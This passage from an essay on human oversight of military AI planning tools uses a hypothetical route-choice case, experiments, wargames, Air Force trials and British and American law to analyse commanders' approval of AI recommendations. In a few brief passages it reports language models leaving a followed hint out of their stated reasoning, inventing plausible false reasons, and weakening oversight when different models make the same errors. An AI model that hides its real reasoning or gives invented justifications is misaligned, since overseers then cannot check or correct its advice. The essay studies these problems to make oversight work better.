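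Paul Lushenko, a U.S. Army officer and scholar, has surveyed military personnel about their attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise his findings, some of them from work with a co-author, as showing that personnel trust AI in theory and have a "conservative understanding" of how it should be used and overseen. This is encouraging, but people who favour strict oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a route in three minutes when forty more are waiting.

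Australian researchers found that AI advice made no difference. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports experiments on 81 trainee officers in 2024, funded by the Australian Army. Each trainee watched twelve clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops, and either used a mouse to shoot or held fire. The stranger might carry a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or camera. Some clips had labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The researchers defined the right decision by the law of war and the rules of engagement they had given the trainees.

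Correct labels did not significantly improve the trainees' decisions, and wrong labels did not significantly worsen them. The object the stranger was carrying mattered far more. In one series of clips, the trainees made the right decision much less often when the object was a camera than when it was a rifle, so the labels did not help where the trainees most needed it. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned that labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the result. They also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves.

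In a longer report on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues accordingly limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in their own perception. Choosing between routes is seldom like that. A commander can't look at six expected deaths the way a trainee can look at the stranger's hands, and so has to trust the estimate or ask how somebody arrived at it.

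### When AI advice slows a decision

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, presented an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan to a group of experts on technology and the region. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe the exercise in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. The experts were offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know more about the system, and they needed to understand why it made its recommendations before they could have any confidence in them. They also wanted to compare its advice with the views of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down.

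This is some evidence that commanders need reasons and that people don't accept whatever a computer tells them. But the participants were not political leaders or serving commanders, and Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how many there were or how much time they lost. The assistant was also new to the participants and had no record of success. A staff that has followed the same tool's advice many times without an obvious disaster will probably question it less.

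The exercise also suggested how the hesitation could disappear. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that if a group saw the system as all-knowing, its members might be reluctant to contradict it, especially when short of time. They also think the AI might end up "effectively running the show" even with a human in the loop.

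### Two hundred recommendations

A commander who can partly tell good advice from bad can still build up a record that looks terrible. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations, 10 of them bad, and the commander rejects 30% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. These rates are invented, but they describe someone who is three times as likely to reject bad advice as good.

| | Bad recommendations | Good recommendations | Total |
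|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7 | 171 | 178 |
| Rejected | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Seven bad recommendations get through, and 19 of the 22 rejections are mistakes. The commander makes the right decision 174 times out of 200 (87%), while someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 190 times (95%). A superior who saw these figures might well tell the commander to stop interfering, and all ten bad recommendations would then go ahead.

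The number of correct decisions is a poor measure, though, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose each bad recommendation would lead to four more expected deaths than the alternative, as in the marsh, and each mistaken rejection delays the unit by an hour. The commander has then prevented 12 expected deaths in exchange for 19 hours of delay, which most armies would surely accept. But if each mistaken rejection sends the unit down a more dangerous road, with one extra expected death, the commander has prevented 12 expected deaths and caused 19. The break-even point is about 0.63 extra expected deaths per mistaken rejection. Whether this commander should keep overriding the tool therefore depends on how much harm each mistaken rejection does, and a count of right and wrong decisions leaves that out.

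Better judgement would do little for the commander's reputation. If a clearer display doubled the share of bad recommendations rejected to 60%, only four would get through, but 19 of 25 rejections would still be mistakes. Improving the tool would make the commander's record look worse. If 2 of 200 recommendations were bad instead of 10, the same commander, without the clearer display, would reject 33 good ones for every bad one caught, compared with about six before. Most rejections are mistaken because good recommendations far outnumber bad ones.

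In practice nobody has such a table. If the battalion takes Route B and loses two soldiers, no one can say for certain what would have happened on Route A, and a battalion will sometimes get through on a bad route without losses, by luck. The army can see, however, that the commander departed from the software's advice 22 times. If one of those marches goes badly, somebody will ask why the commander rejected the advice, but if an approved march goes badly, the commander can point to the recommendation. An officer who expects to be blamed for losses therefore has a reason to agree with the tool.

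An army could make better use of the commander's judgement by treating each rejection as a request for a second look. Of the 22 recommendations the commander rejects, 3 are bad, or 14%, compared with 5% of the whole set, so the commander's doubts are informative even though they are usually wrong. A staff could recheck 22 plans much more easily than 200 and reinstate the good ones. This would not catch the seven bad plans that the commander did not doubt.

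### What approval achieves

A commander's approval can stop gross errors. If the software sent the battalion over a collapsed bridge or estimated 600 deaths instead of 6, almost any officer would notice within seconds. Approval is much less likely to stop an error that produces a plausible plan. Route B, for example, is a real road that an ordinary staff might have proposed.

The commander may also have information that the software lacks. The drivers may not have slept, or a village elder may have said that morning that the road was mined. The September hearing opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, firing to celebrate the wedding. An automatic detector could have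 reported the gun correctly and still supported the wrong decision. Ellison was close enough to see the man's face, but an officer approving a list of routes from a distant headquarters has little such knowledge to add unless somebody on the ground has reported it.

Approval also identifies a person who made the decision. The law of war places duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, and a military order needs an officer with the authority to give it. Having a named decision-maker is useful even if that person catches no errors, because investigators then know whom to question about what the headquarters knew. But the signature doesn't prove that the person understood the plan, or that anybody weighed the deaths against the birds, even if an army cites it as proof.

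### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials, it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had stood inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

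U.S. military investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike, but as of the September hearing the Pentagon had not released their findings. More than 120 Democratic members of the House wrote on 12 March to ask whether AI, including Maven, had helped to identify the school as a target. The public does not know whether any AI tool suggested the school, ranked it or played no part. The public also does not know what the person who approved the strike saw, how much time that person had, or whether anybody raised a doubt.

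The history of the wall suggests that somebody may have relied on an old record of the base, but this is only a guess. Even if it is right, the mistake need not have involved AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American analysts relied on outdated maps. The Minab strike is therefore not evidence that software misled a commander, and striking a target is different from choosing a route. It does show that a military process that requires human judgement can still end in the destruction of a school that had advertised online for years.

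The public may not learn much more from official reports. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongly targeting civilians. The Pentagon does not have to disclose AI involvement in its annual report on civilian casualties, and she proposed that it do so. In May the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that a senior committee had stopped meeting. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets accurately. He also warned against blaming AI for every problem, since commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept.

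### What the person approving needs

A commander's approval of a route is a formality unless the commander has time for at least one real check. An army can provide that time by sending each commander fewer decisions. If routine supply runs on safe roads went to a junior officer or moved under standing orders, a commander with 20 risky marches to approve in ten hours would have half an hour for each instead of three minutes. The army should not rely on the tool alone to decide which marches are risky. If it sorted them by the tool's casualty estimate, an underestimate of a road's danger would also keep the march from reaching the commander.

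The commander also needs to see the consequences of each route and how old the figures are. In the marsh case, the screen would show the date the wildlife feed last changed. If an old record led to the Minab strike, a date beside the target's description might have prompted somebody to look for a newer record. Dates are easy to display, and they are less likely than a paragraph of reasons to make a bad plan more persuasive.

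A commander can refuse a plan much more easily when there is another one to choose. The screen should therefore show at least one route that differs substantially from the recommended one, ideally one proposed by a person. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using AI to challenge a preferred plan and make sure a group has considered all the major alternatives. This could put Route C back under consideration, but it would not expose the faulty bird count if the challenging AI used the same feed.

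Finally, the commander needs real authority to refuse. An officer who has to write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click will accept more of them, even if regulations require independent judgement. Requiring one sentence either way would remove the difference. The recommendation must also arrive before other units have built their plans around it. Once the artillery has its timetable and the engineers have reserved the bridge for Route B, a battalion commander who prefers Route A has to ask several other headquarters to start again. If the plan goes ahead unless someone objects in time, as it could with a human "on the loop", a commander who is asleep or answering another call has in effect approved it.

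## Relying on tests and cross-checks instead of explanations

Giving a commander the means to check a route takes headquarters time and makes the software more expensive to design. Several writers think armies would do better to spend that time and money on other safeguards. An army could test the tool until it knows how often it fails, have officers practise with it until they know how it tends to behave, or run several tools on the same problem and see whether the results match. None of these methods requires an explanation from the tool, and if they worked well enough, demanding one might only slow everybody down.

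### Knowing the tool as a handler knows a dog

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes the fullest case for this approach. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations are useful, but mainly to the engineers who build a system and the people who repair it. Soldiers in action need to predict what the system will do, which they can learn to do without knowing why it does it. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, have been in service for decades. Soldiers don't have to become engineers to learn in training when these weapons will and won't work.

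Wood compares more complicated systems to army dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with one for long enough knows when it will behave and when it might not. Wood says he can tell apart at least six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it first. A written description would be of little use to a stranger, who might read that the sniffing gets faster when there is food but wouldn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

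Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. Short ones leave out the subtle factors that matter. In an example he cites from Rudin, an image classifier marked the parts of a dog's picture that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the parts that counted for "transverse flute", and the two maps looked almost the same. Long explanations take more time than a soldier in combat has. Either kind may convince an army that anyone who reads the explanations can run the system, leading it to cut back on training and treat explainability as a formality. The experiments in which reasons persuaded people to follow wrong advice give this worry some support.

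The comparison with dogs depends on feedback, however. When Buddy sniffs for a sandwich, his owner can look and know within seconds whether there was one. A commander who follows the tool's route never finds out what would have happened on the other one, so even a hundred marches may reveal very little about whether the tool chooses well. Officers would at least learn how it usually behaves. An officer who had used the tool beside the same marsh for months might notice that it had begun to avoid the place, but one whose battalion arrived yesterday would not. A supplier can also replace the software overnight under the same name. Wood warns that familiarity with one opaque system does not carry over to a similar one. By that reasoning, officers would have to start learning again after every substantial update.

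His division between users and repairers also fails in the marsh case. Engineers investigate when somebody reports a fault, but the commander, who was best placed to notice this one, saw only "Route B".

Wood's main historical example is the Vincennes, whose crew killed all 290 people aboard the Iranian airliner. He blames poor teamwork between people and machines and says that opacity had nothing to do with it. The account he quotes mentions overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues describe nearly the opposite mistake, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification. On either account, the crew didn't need an explanation of how the system worked. But a better interface might have saved the airliner, and a poor display is one thing that makes a tool opaque. Wood objects to explanations of a system's inner workings, and his objections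 have little force against a table of expected deaths on each route.

### People cannot explain themselves either

Another objection is that requiring explanations would hold software to a higher standard than officers. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) collects psychological experiments in which people failed to explain their own choices. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. When asked why, none of them mentioned the words, and they said, for instance, that their mothers used it. In another, people picked the more attractive of two women from photographs. The experimenter then sometimes showed them the woman they had rejected and asked why they had chosen her. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they readily gave reasons, such as liking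 earrings.

Kovite, a military lawyer, supports explainable AI because she expects well-designed software to report its reasoning more accurately than people can. This now looks optimistic for language models. In Young's test, some models followed a hint and left it out of their stated reasoning, much as the students who chose Tide did.

A better answer to the objection is that armies don't rely on officers knowing their own motives. An officer may unknowingly favour Route A because of a bad memory of another road, but the commander can still check the casualty estimates, weights and arithmetic in the staff's matrix. Holding software to the same standard would mean requiring it to produce the same kind of matrix.

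Kovite's account of the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows that a reason is of little use when it contains nothing to check. The strike killed about 40 civilians. One of the aircraft's crew had asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile, which only repeated the assumption the crew member had questioned. The crew were looking at the wrong building, and a fresh description of the target might have exposed the mistake.

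### What proven accuracy can justify

Medicine offers a good precedent for relying on tests instead of explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified prescribing them. London would accept an opaque diagnostic system if careful studies had shown it to be accurate at a particular task and doctors used it only for that task.

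Medical history gives reason to be suspicious of good explanations. In the 1980s, American doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. The reasoning was good, but in 1989 a large trial found that although two of the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, patients who took them were more likely to die than patients given a placebo.

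But a doctor who can't say how lithium works can still warn a patient that it may damage the kidneys. The equivalent warning for a march is the number of expected deaths. London's argument therefore counts against requiring an explanation of how the tool works, but not against showing commanders the expected consequences of its advice.

It also needs proof of accuracy, and the amount of proof is easy to underestimate. If a tool fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

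(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is -2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. A tool that fails once in 2,000 trials on average is twice as reliable as required, but it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

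A battalion that marched every day would take more than eight years to complete 3,000 trials. Nine battalions could do it in eleven months, but by then the supplier would probably have changed the software. The ground, enemy and data in the trials must also resemble those in actual use, so past marches are a poor sample for a future war. A simulator can produce 3,000 marches overnight, but they only measure how well the tool performs under simulated conditions.

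Testers also need to be able to recognize a failure. In a drug trial, they can count the patients who died. In a trial of the marsh tool, someone has to judge whether sparing 380 pairs of birds but losing four soldiers is a failure, and they can do that only if they see both figures. A tester who checked only whether Route B was passable and led to the town would record a success.

Some useful tests need only a few runs. For example, testers could double each feed in turn before the tool enters service. In the marsh, only doubling the wildlife count would switch the recommendation to Route B. Wood would presumably approve, since he wants people to know what a system will do given various inputs. But such a test works only if somebody thinks of the fault beforehand.

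### The Air Force's trials

The U.S. Air Force has published some results from its trials of software that plans operations, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle staff's work, and the Air Force compared the results with those of crews working unaided. Press reports of the 2025 trials have quoted very different figures, partly because the trials tested different tasks. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official account by Henley, lists three tasks: recommending what could be done about a target, ranking the means of doing it, and adding the supporting forces that make up a complete course of action.

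| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Build complete courses of action |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time taken by people | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's options judged valid | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| People's options judged valid | No figure, but "on par" with the software | 48% |

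The speed figures are the most confused part of the record. Major General Robert Claude, who helps to run the programme, said that in DASH 2 the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The 400-fold difference given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) is the reporter's own calculation, which divides one rate by the other. Comparing only the waiting times makes the software 120 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, as saying that recommendations were "16-fold faster". He must have been comparing something else, perhaps the time people needed when they worked with the software.

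The counts of options also differ. In Claude's figures, the software produced just over three times as many options as the people did. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports 30 times as many, and adds that two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, so an officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to one problem. Whichever multiple is right, staff would spend their time checking options and choosing among them.

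According to the official account, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but Claude told reporters soon afterwards that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true, because people's plans often fail too. The official account also mentions a tool whose validity would have risen from 70% to more than 90% after one adjustment, but the higher figure is a forecast for a corrected version. In an example Claude gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather, an error that a busy officer could easily approve.

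The results of DASH 3 look much better. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's options were 97% "viable and tactically valid", against 48% for people, and that the organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). Ohlund himself qualified the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and they had to solve them under time pressure after reading about 20 pages of new material. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. The supplier of the best tool had cleaned up its data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating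 the written guidance into a form the software could use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how a trained staff performs at its normal work, and the 97% comes from one tool under good conditions. Henley also reports that the simulation could not fully include the weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% therefore does not show that anyone had corrected the kind of mistake Claude described after the previous trial.

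Both accounts also omit the number of options behind the 97%. If it were 97 out of 100, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 7.6%. Even a true failure rate of 3% would be 30 times the rate of 1 in 1,000. "Viable and tactically valid" is also the wrong test for the marsh, because Route B is both.

The trials do give Wood some support on practice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she had arrived sceptical, found some of the software's plans to be "about 80% solutions", and came to trust it as a starting point. A handler has this kind of knowledge, but knowing that a plan is usually about 80% right doesn't tell her which parts are wrong.

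In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger trial called MASH. Developers sat behind the crews and changed the software during the trial, and an Air Force researcher reported that the plans were markedly better in the second week. This is the repair work Wood has in mind, although tools adjusted to one set of crews and problems may do less well with others. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis was not yet finished. Another DASH followed in July, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley and DefenseScoop on MASH, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* on the July trial, do not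 give the share of plans judged viable, so readers cannot tell from them whether the software has become more reliable or only faster.

### Plans that nobody can follow

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, go further than Wood and think that the best plans may be beyond explanation. In 1863 General Grant abandoned his supply lines and marched his army deep into enemy territory to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate Sherman expected a disaster, but the city fell. Hill, of the U.S. Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as strange to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. They cite a 2016 move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it helped beat one of the world's best players. An AI that had to justify such a plan might offer a comforting story unrelated to its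 calculations.

If they are right, a commander who may act only on a plan he or she can fully follow will sometimes turn down the better plan, and soldiers will die as a result. Anyone who wants complete explanations has to accept those deaths. But Sherman, though he doubted that Grant's plan would work, understood it well enough to name its chief danger, which was an army cut off in hostile country. A program that finds a brilliant route for reasons nobody can follow can still display an estimate of how many soldiers will die on it.

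Go is also an easier case than war. Its rules are exact, a program can play millions of practice games, and winning is the only goal, so nothing else has to be weighed against it.

### Agreement among several tools

Hill and Blair propose replacing explanations with a method borrowed from artillery, where gunners fire only when two independent calculations of the firing data match. Several independently built AIs would work on the same problem, and a plan would go to the commander as trustworthy only if the AIs agreed on it. If they disagreed, a human would investigate why.

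The method could save a lot of attention. Suppose three tools are each wrong 5% of the time, independently. All three would be right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases, so a human would need to look into only about 29 of 200 recommendations. An officer with ten hours could spend about 21 minutes on each, instead of three minutes on each of the 200. The method suits Hill and Blair's example less well. Probably only one tool would produce a plan as odd as Grant's, so the recommendations would differ and the plan would go to a human who still could not follow it.

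How safe the agreed plans are depends almost entirely on whether the tools err independently. The table shows how often all three tools are wrong at once under three assumptions. Each tool is wrong 5% of the time in every row.

| How the errors are related | All three wrong | Per 8,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0125% | 1 |
| One case in 100 misleads all three, other errors independent | 1.007% | about 81 |
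| Always wrong together | 5% | 400 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. In 1% of cases, a shared fault such as a bad map misleads every tool. Each tool errs in 5% of cases overall, so its separate errors must occur in about 4.04% of the remaining cases. All three tools make separate errors at once in only 0.0404³, or about 0.007%, of those cases. Nearly all the risk that the three tools are wrong together comes from the shared fault, so a fourth tool of the same kind would leave that risk at about 1%.

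Correlated errors also make the system look better than it is. Independent tools disagree in about one case in seven, while tools that always fail together never disagree. A headquarters whose tools disagree less and less often might conclude that they are improving when they have only become more alike.

Language models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and suppliers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)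 found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the 60% does not measure how often two models are wrong together, so planners should not put it into a formula for march plans. It is still a good reason not to assume that models err independently just because three different firms supplied them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the wider danger "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that headquarters that share the same AI designs lose the variety of thinking they need to recognise deception and surprise.

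The marsh example shows that tools can fail together even if their designers have never met. Suppose three suppliers build separate optimisers that all keep the earlier weights of 100 for a soldier and 10 for an hour, but each chooses a different weight for a breeding pair.

| Supplier's weight on a breeding pair | Route chosen with correct counts | Route chosen with doubled counts |
|---|---|---|
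| 0.8 | A | B |
| 1 | A | B |
| 1.2 | B | B |

With correct data, the three tools disagree, so under Hill and Blair's rule a human would investigate and find that the choice is close. Once the feed starts counting individual birds, all three recommend Route B. Because the fault has removed the disagreement, no human investigates, and the battalion takes the shelled road.

Cross-checks in artillery have the same weakness. Two gunners who calculate separately from the same wrong target location will agree, and their shells will land in the wrong place. Hill and Blair suggest that the AIs might use different algorithms or training data, but in the marsh example the tools would also have needed different sources for the day's figures. If the second supplier's tool had taken its wildlife count from a survey of the marsh, it would have kept recommending Route A.

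## Answering for the decision to soldiers, families and courts

Even if the army tested its tools thoroughly and gave each one its own source of data, so that explanations no longer led to better routes, many people would still want the commander to have a reason for choosing Route B. A commander has to answer for the march to the soldiers on it, to their families and perhaps to a court, and can hardly do so without knowing what the choice was based on. The disappointing experiments on explanations do little to weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on explanations helping people catch mistakes.

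### Reasons for people who must obey

Unlike a civilian, who can usually refuse a job they think is too dangerous, a soldier commits an offence by refusing a lawful order, even one that will probably get somebody killed. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1981 that officers have responsibilities upward to their superiors, downward to their soldiers, whose lives they must not waste, and outward to the civilians whom the fighting endangers.

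A commander who says "the software recommended it" has told the soldiers where the order came from, but not why they should run the risk. The reason might be that Route A is mined, or that using it would disturb the nests of a rare bird. Few commanders would be willing to give the second reason to a battalion about to drive within range of enemy guns. A commander who expected to have to give a reason would have looked for one, and might have rejected the recommended route after finding it, even without discovering the error in the wildlife feed.

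Carroll (2026), writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, finds a similar standard in Australian military doctrine, which expects leaders to make decisions they can justify to subordinates, peers and the public. Carroll fears that commanders will fail to meet this standard if they cannot explain a tool's conclusions.

Soldiers might reasonably reply that they care more about surviving than about getting an explanation. If an opaque tool lost two soldiers in every hundred marches and an explainable one lost three, most of them would presumably choose the opaque one. But the commander could still explain that the army chose this tool because it loses fewer people than any other it has tested. That reason is honest, provided that the testers counted soldiers' deaths and the tool is still designed to prevent them. In the marsh, the tool was sacrificing soldiers' lives for another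 goal, and nobody could have learned this from a good average over past marches.

Armies also withhold reasons deliberately. Commanders may not tell a battalion making a feint that its attack is meant only to draw the enemy away from the real one, because a captured soldier could reveal the plan. But someone at a higher headquarters knows the reason and can give it to the survivors afterwards, whereas nobody may ever be able to give the reason for an opaque tool's advice.

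### When the plan fails on the road

The more practical argument comes from mission command, an approach to giving orders that has roots in nineteenth-century Prussia and has been adopted by the U.S. Army and many of its allies. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide much of how to do it. Orders include the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Subordinates who know the purpose can still pursue it when the plan fails and they cannot reach headquarters.

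Suppose the company leading the march finds Route B blocked after two hours, and its radios are jammed. Its commander can wait within range of the guns or turn back and take Route A. If the battalion avoided Route A because of mines, she should stay off it. If another unit needed that road until noon, she could use it in the afternoon. If the only reason was the birds, she would probably take it at once. If her order was only "take Route B to the town", she has no way to know which to do.

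This supports only a narrow demand for explanation. The battalion commander can state the purpose of the operation, such as seizing the town's bridge for the brigade, without help from the software. But he or she can't give the reason for rejecting the obvious alternative without an explanation. For that, the commander needs an answer to "Why not A?" but doesn't need an account of the tool's inner workings.

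A false answer would be worse here than none. If a language model had invented the reason that the marsh was too soft for vehicles, and the battalion commander had passed it on, the company would have stayed under fire to avoid ground that could have supported them. If the commander had admitted to not knowing why the software preferred Route B, the company could at least have checked the marsh.

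### The law on harming others

Most legal writing about responsibility for military AI concerns harm to people outside the force. Additional Protocol I's rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl calls this one of the few places where the law of war clearly implies a human decision-maker. She says experts tend to imagine this person as perfectly rational and in control of the technology. She would rather treat control as shared by many people over a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the review after its use.

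Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An opaque targeting tool makes it hard to judge what a commander should have known.

Neither body of law helps the soldiers on Route B much. The rules on attacks don't cover a march, and command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Choosing a road badly and losing one's own soldiers is not normally a war crime, and a program does not count as a subordinate who can commit one. A court-martial could try an officer for neglect of duty, but an officer who followed the army's approved software would have an obvious defence.

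Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, strengthens that defence in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He argues that commanders may assume the systems their state issues them are lawful, within any limits the state has set for their use. This seems fair to commanders, but a lawful system can still recommend an unwise route.

### What a British family could ask

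The law on risking one's own troops gets less attention. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), in which injured soldiers and relatives of the dead sued over events in Iraq. One claim resembles the marsh example. In July 2005 Private Phillip Hewett was driving the first of three lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers in Al Amarah. The patrol heard an explosion near the stadium and took the only road there to investigate. A bomb exploded beside his vehicle and killed him and two others. His mother, Susan Smith, argued among other things that the ministry should have provided better vehicles and sent others ahead to clear and plan the route.

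Other claimants sued because one British tank fired on another in 2003. They blamed poor training and the lack of equipment to identify friendly vehicles and show the crew which way they were facing. They took care not to criticise the men who fired.

The ministry asked the courts to reject the claims without a trial. It relied partly on combat immunity, a rule that excludes liability for negligence during active operations against the enemy. It also argued that the right to life in article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights did not protect these soldiers. All seven judges of the UK Supreme Court held that the soldiers in the Land Rovers were within Britain's jurisdiction under the Convention, and a majority let all the claims go to trial. Two of the seven would have thrown out every claim, and a third would have thrown out those about the tanks.

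The judgment did not find the ministry at fault. Lord Hope, who wrote for the majority, thought it "far from clear" that the families could prove a breach of article 2. In 2017 the defence secretary apologised to Hewett's mother for the delay in replacing the vehicles.

Lord Hope put high-level decisions tied to political judgement, and actions in direct contact with the enemy, largely beyond the reach of article 2. For decisions between these two, a court must look at the facts of each case and allow commanders wide discretion. He wrote that deaths resulting from "bad planning or inadequate appreciation of the risks" should not escape scrutiny, but that courts should be "very slow indeed" to question commanders on the ground. He refused to extend combat immunity to training and equipment decisions made well before the fighting, when "there is time to think things through".

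The family of a soldier killed on Route B would therefore do best to ask why the ministry used software that accepted a change of units without any check, and whose job it was to warn the people who maintained it. Officials would have settled these matters far from the enemy, as they did with the tanks' equipment. The commander's approval would be harder to challenge, because a judge would be unlikely to examine a choice made under shellfire and would show great deference when examining one made in safety the night before.

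That deference may be weaker when the advice is opaque. Courts defer to political and military judgement on the assumption that somebody exercised it. In the marsh, nobody with authority weighed the soldiers against the birds. No court has ruled on such a case, but the family's lawyers would surely argue this. A commander who had seen the expected deaths and accepted them for a stated reason would have a better defence.

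Families also have limited time to bring a claim. According to the UK Government's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 guidance*, they have three years for injury or death and one year for a claim under the Human Rights Act, although a court may extend both. The UK Government's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) describe an absolute limit of six years from the incident or the date of knowledge. A family could use up much of that time before suspecting that wildlife was involved in the death.

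### What an American family could ask

An American family could demand almost no answers from the government in court. One of the cases the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Feres v. United States* (1950) concerned a soldier who died in a barracks fire in New York State. His executor argued that the Army knew or should have known the heating was unsafe. The court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, does not cover injuries to soldiers that arise from activity "incident to service".

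Judges have since applied this rule to deaths that had little to do with war. Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was riding home from his air base for lunch with his family in 2021 when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van in front of him. In *Beck v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to hear his widow's case. Justice Sotomayor called *Feres* "a difficult decision to justify" but wanted Congress to change it. Justice Thomas, who would have heard the case, listed the three justifications the court had settled on: the federal character of the government's relationship with its forces, the benefits that injured soldiers and bereaved families already receive, and the danger of drawing judges into sensitive military affairs.

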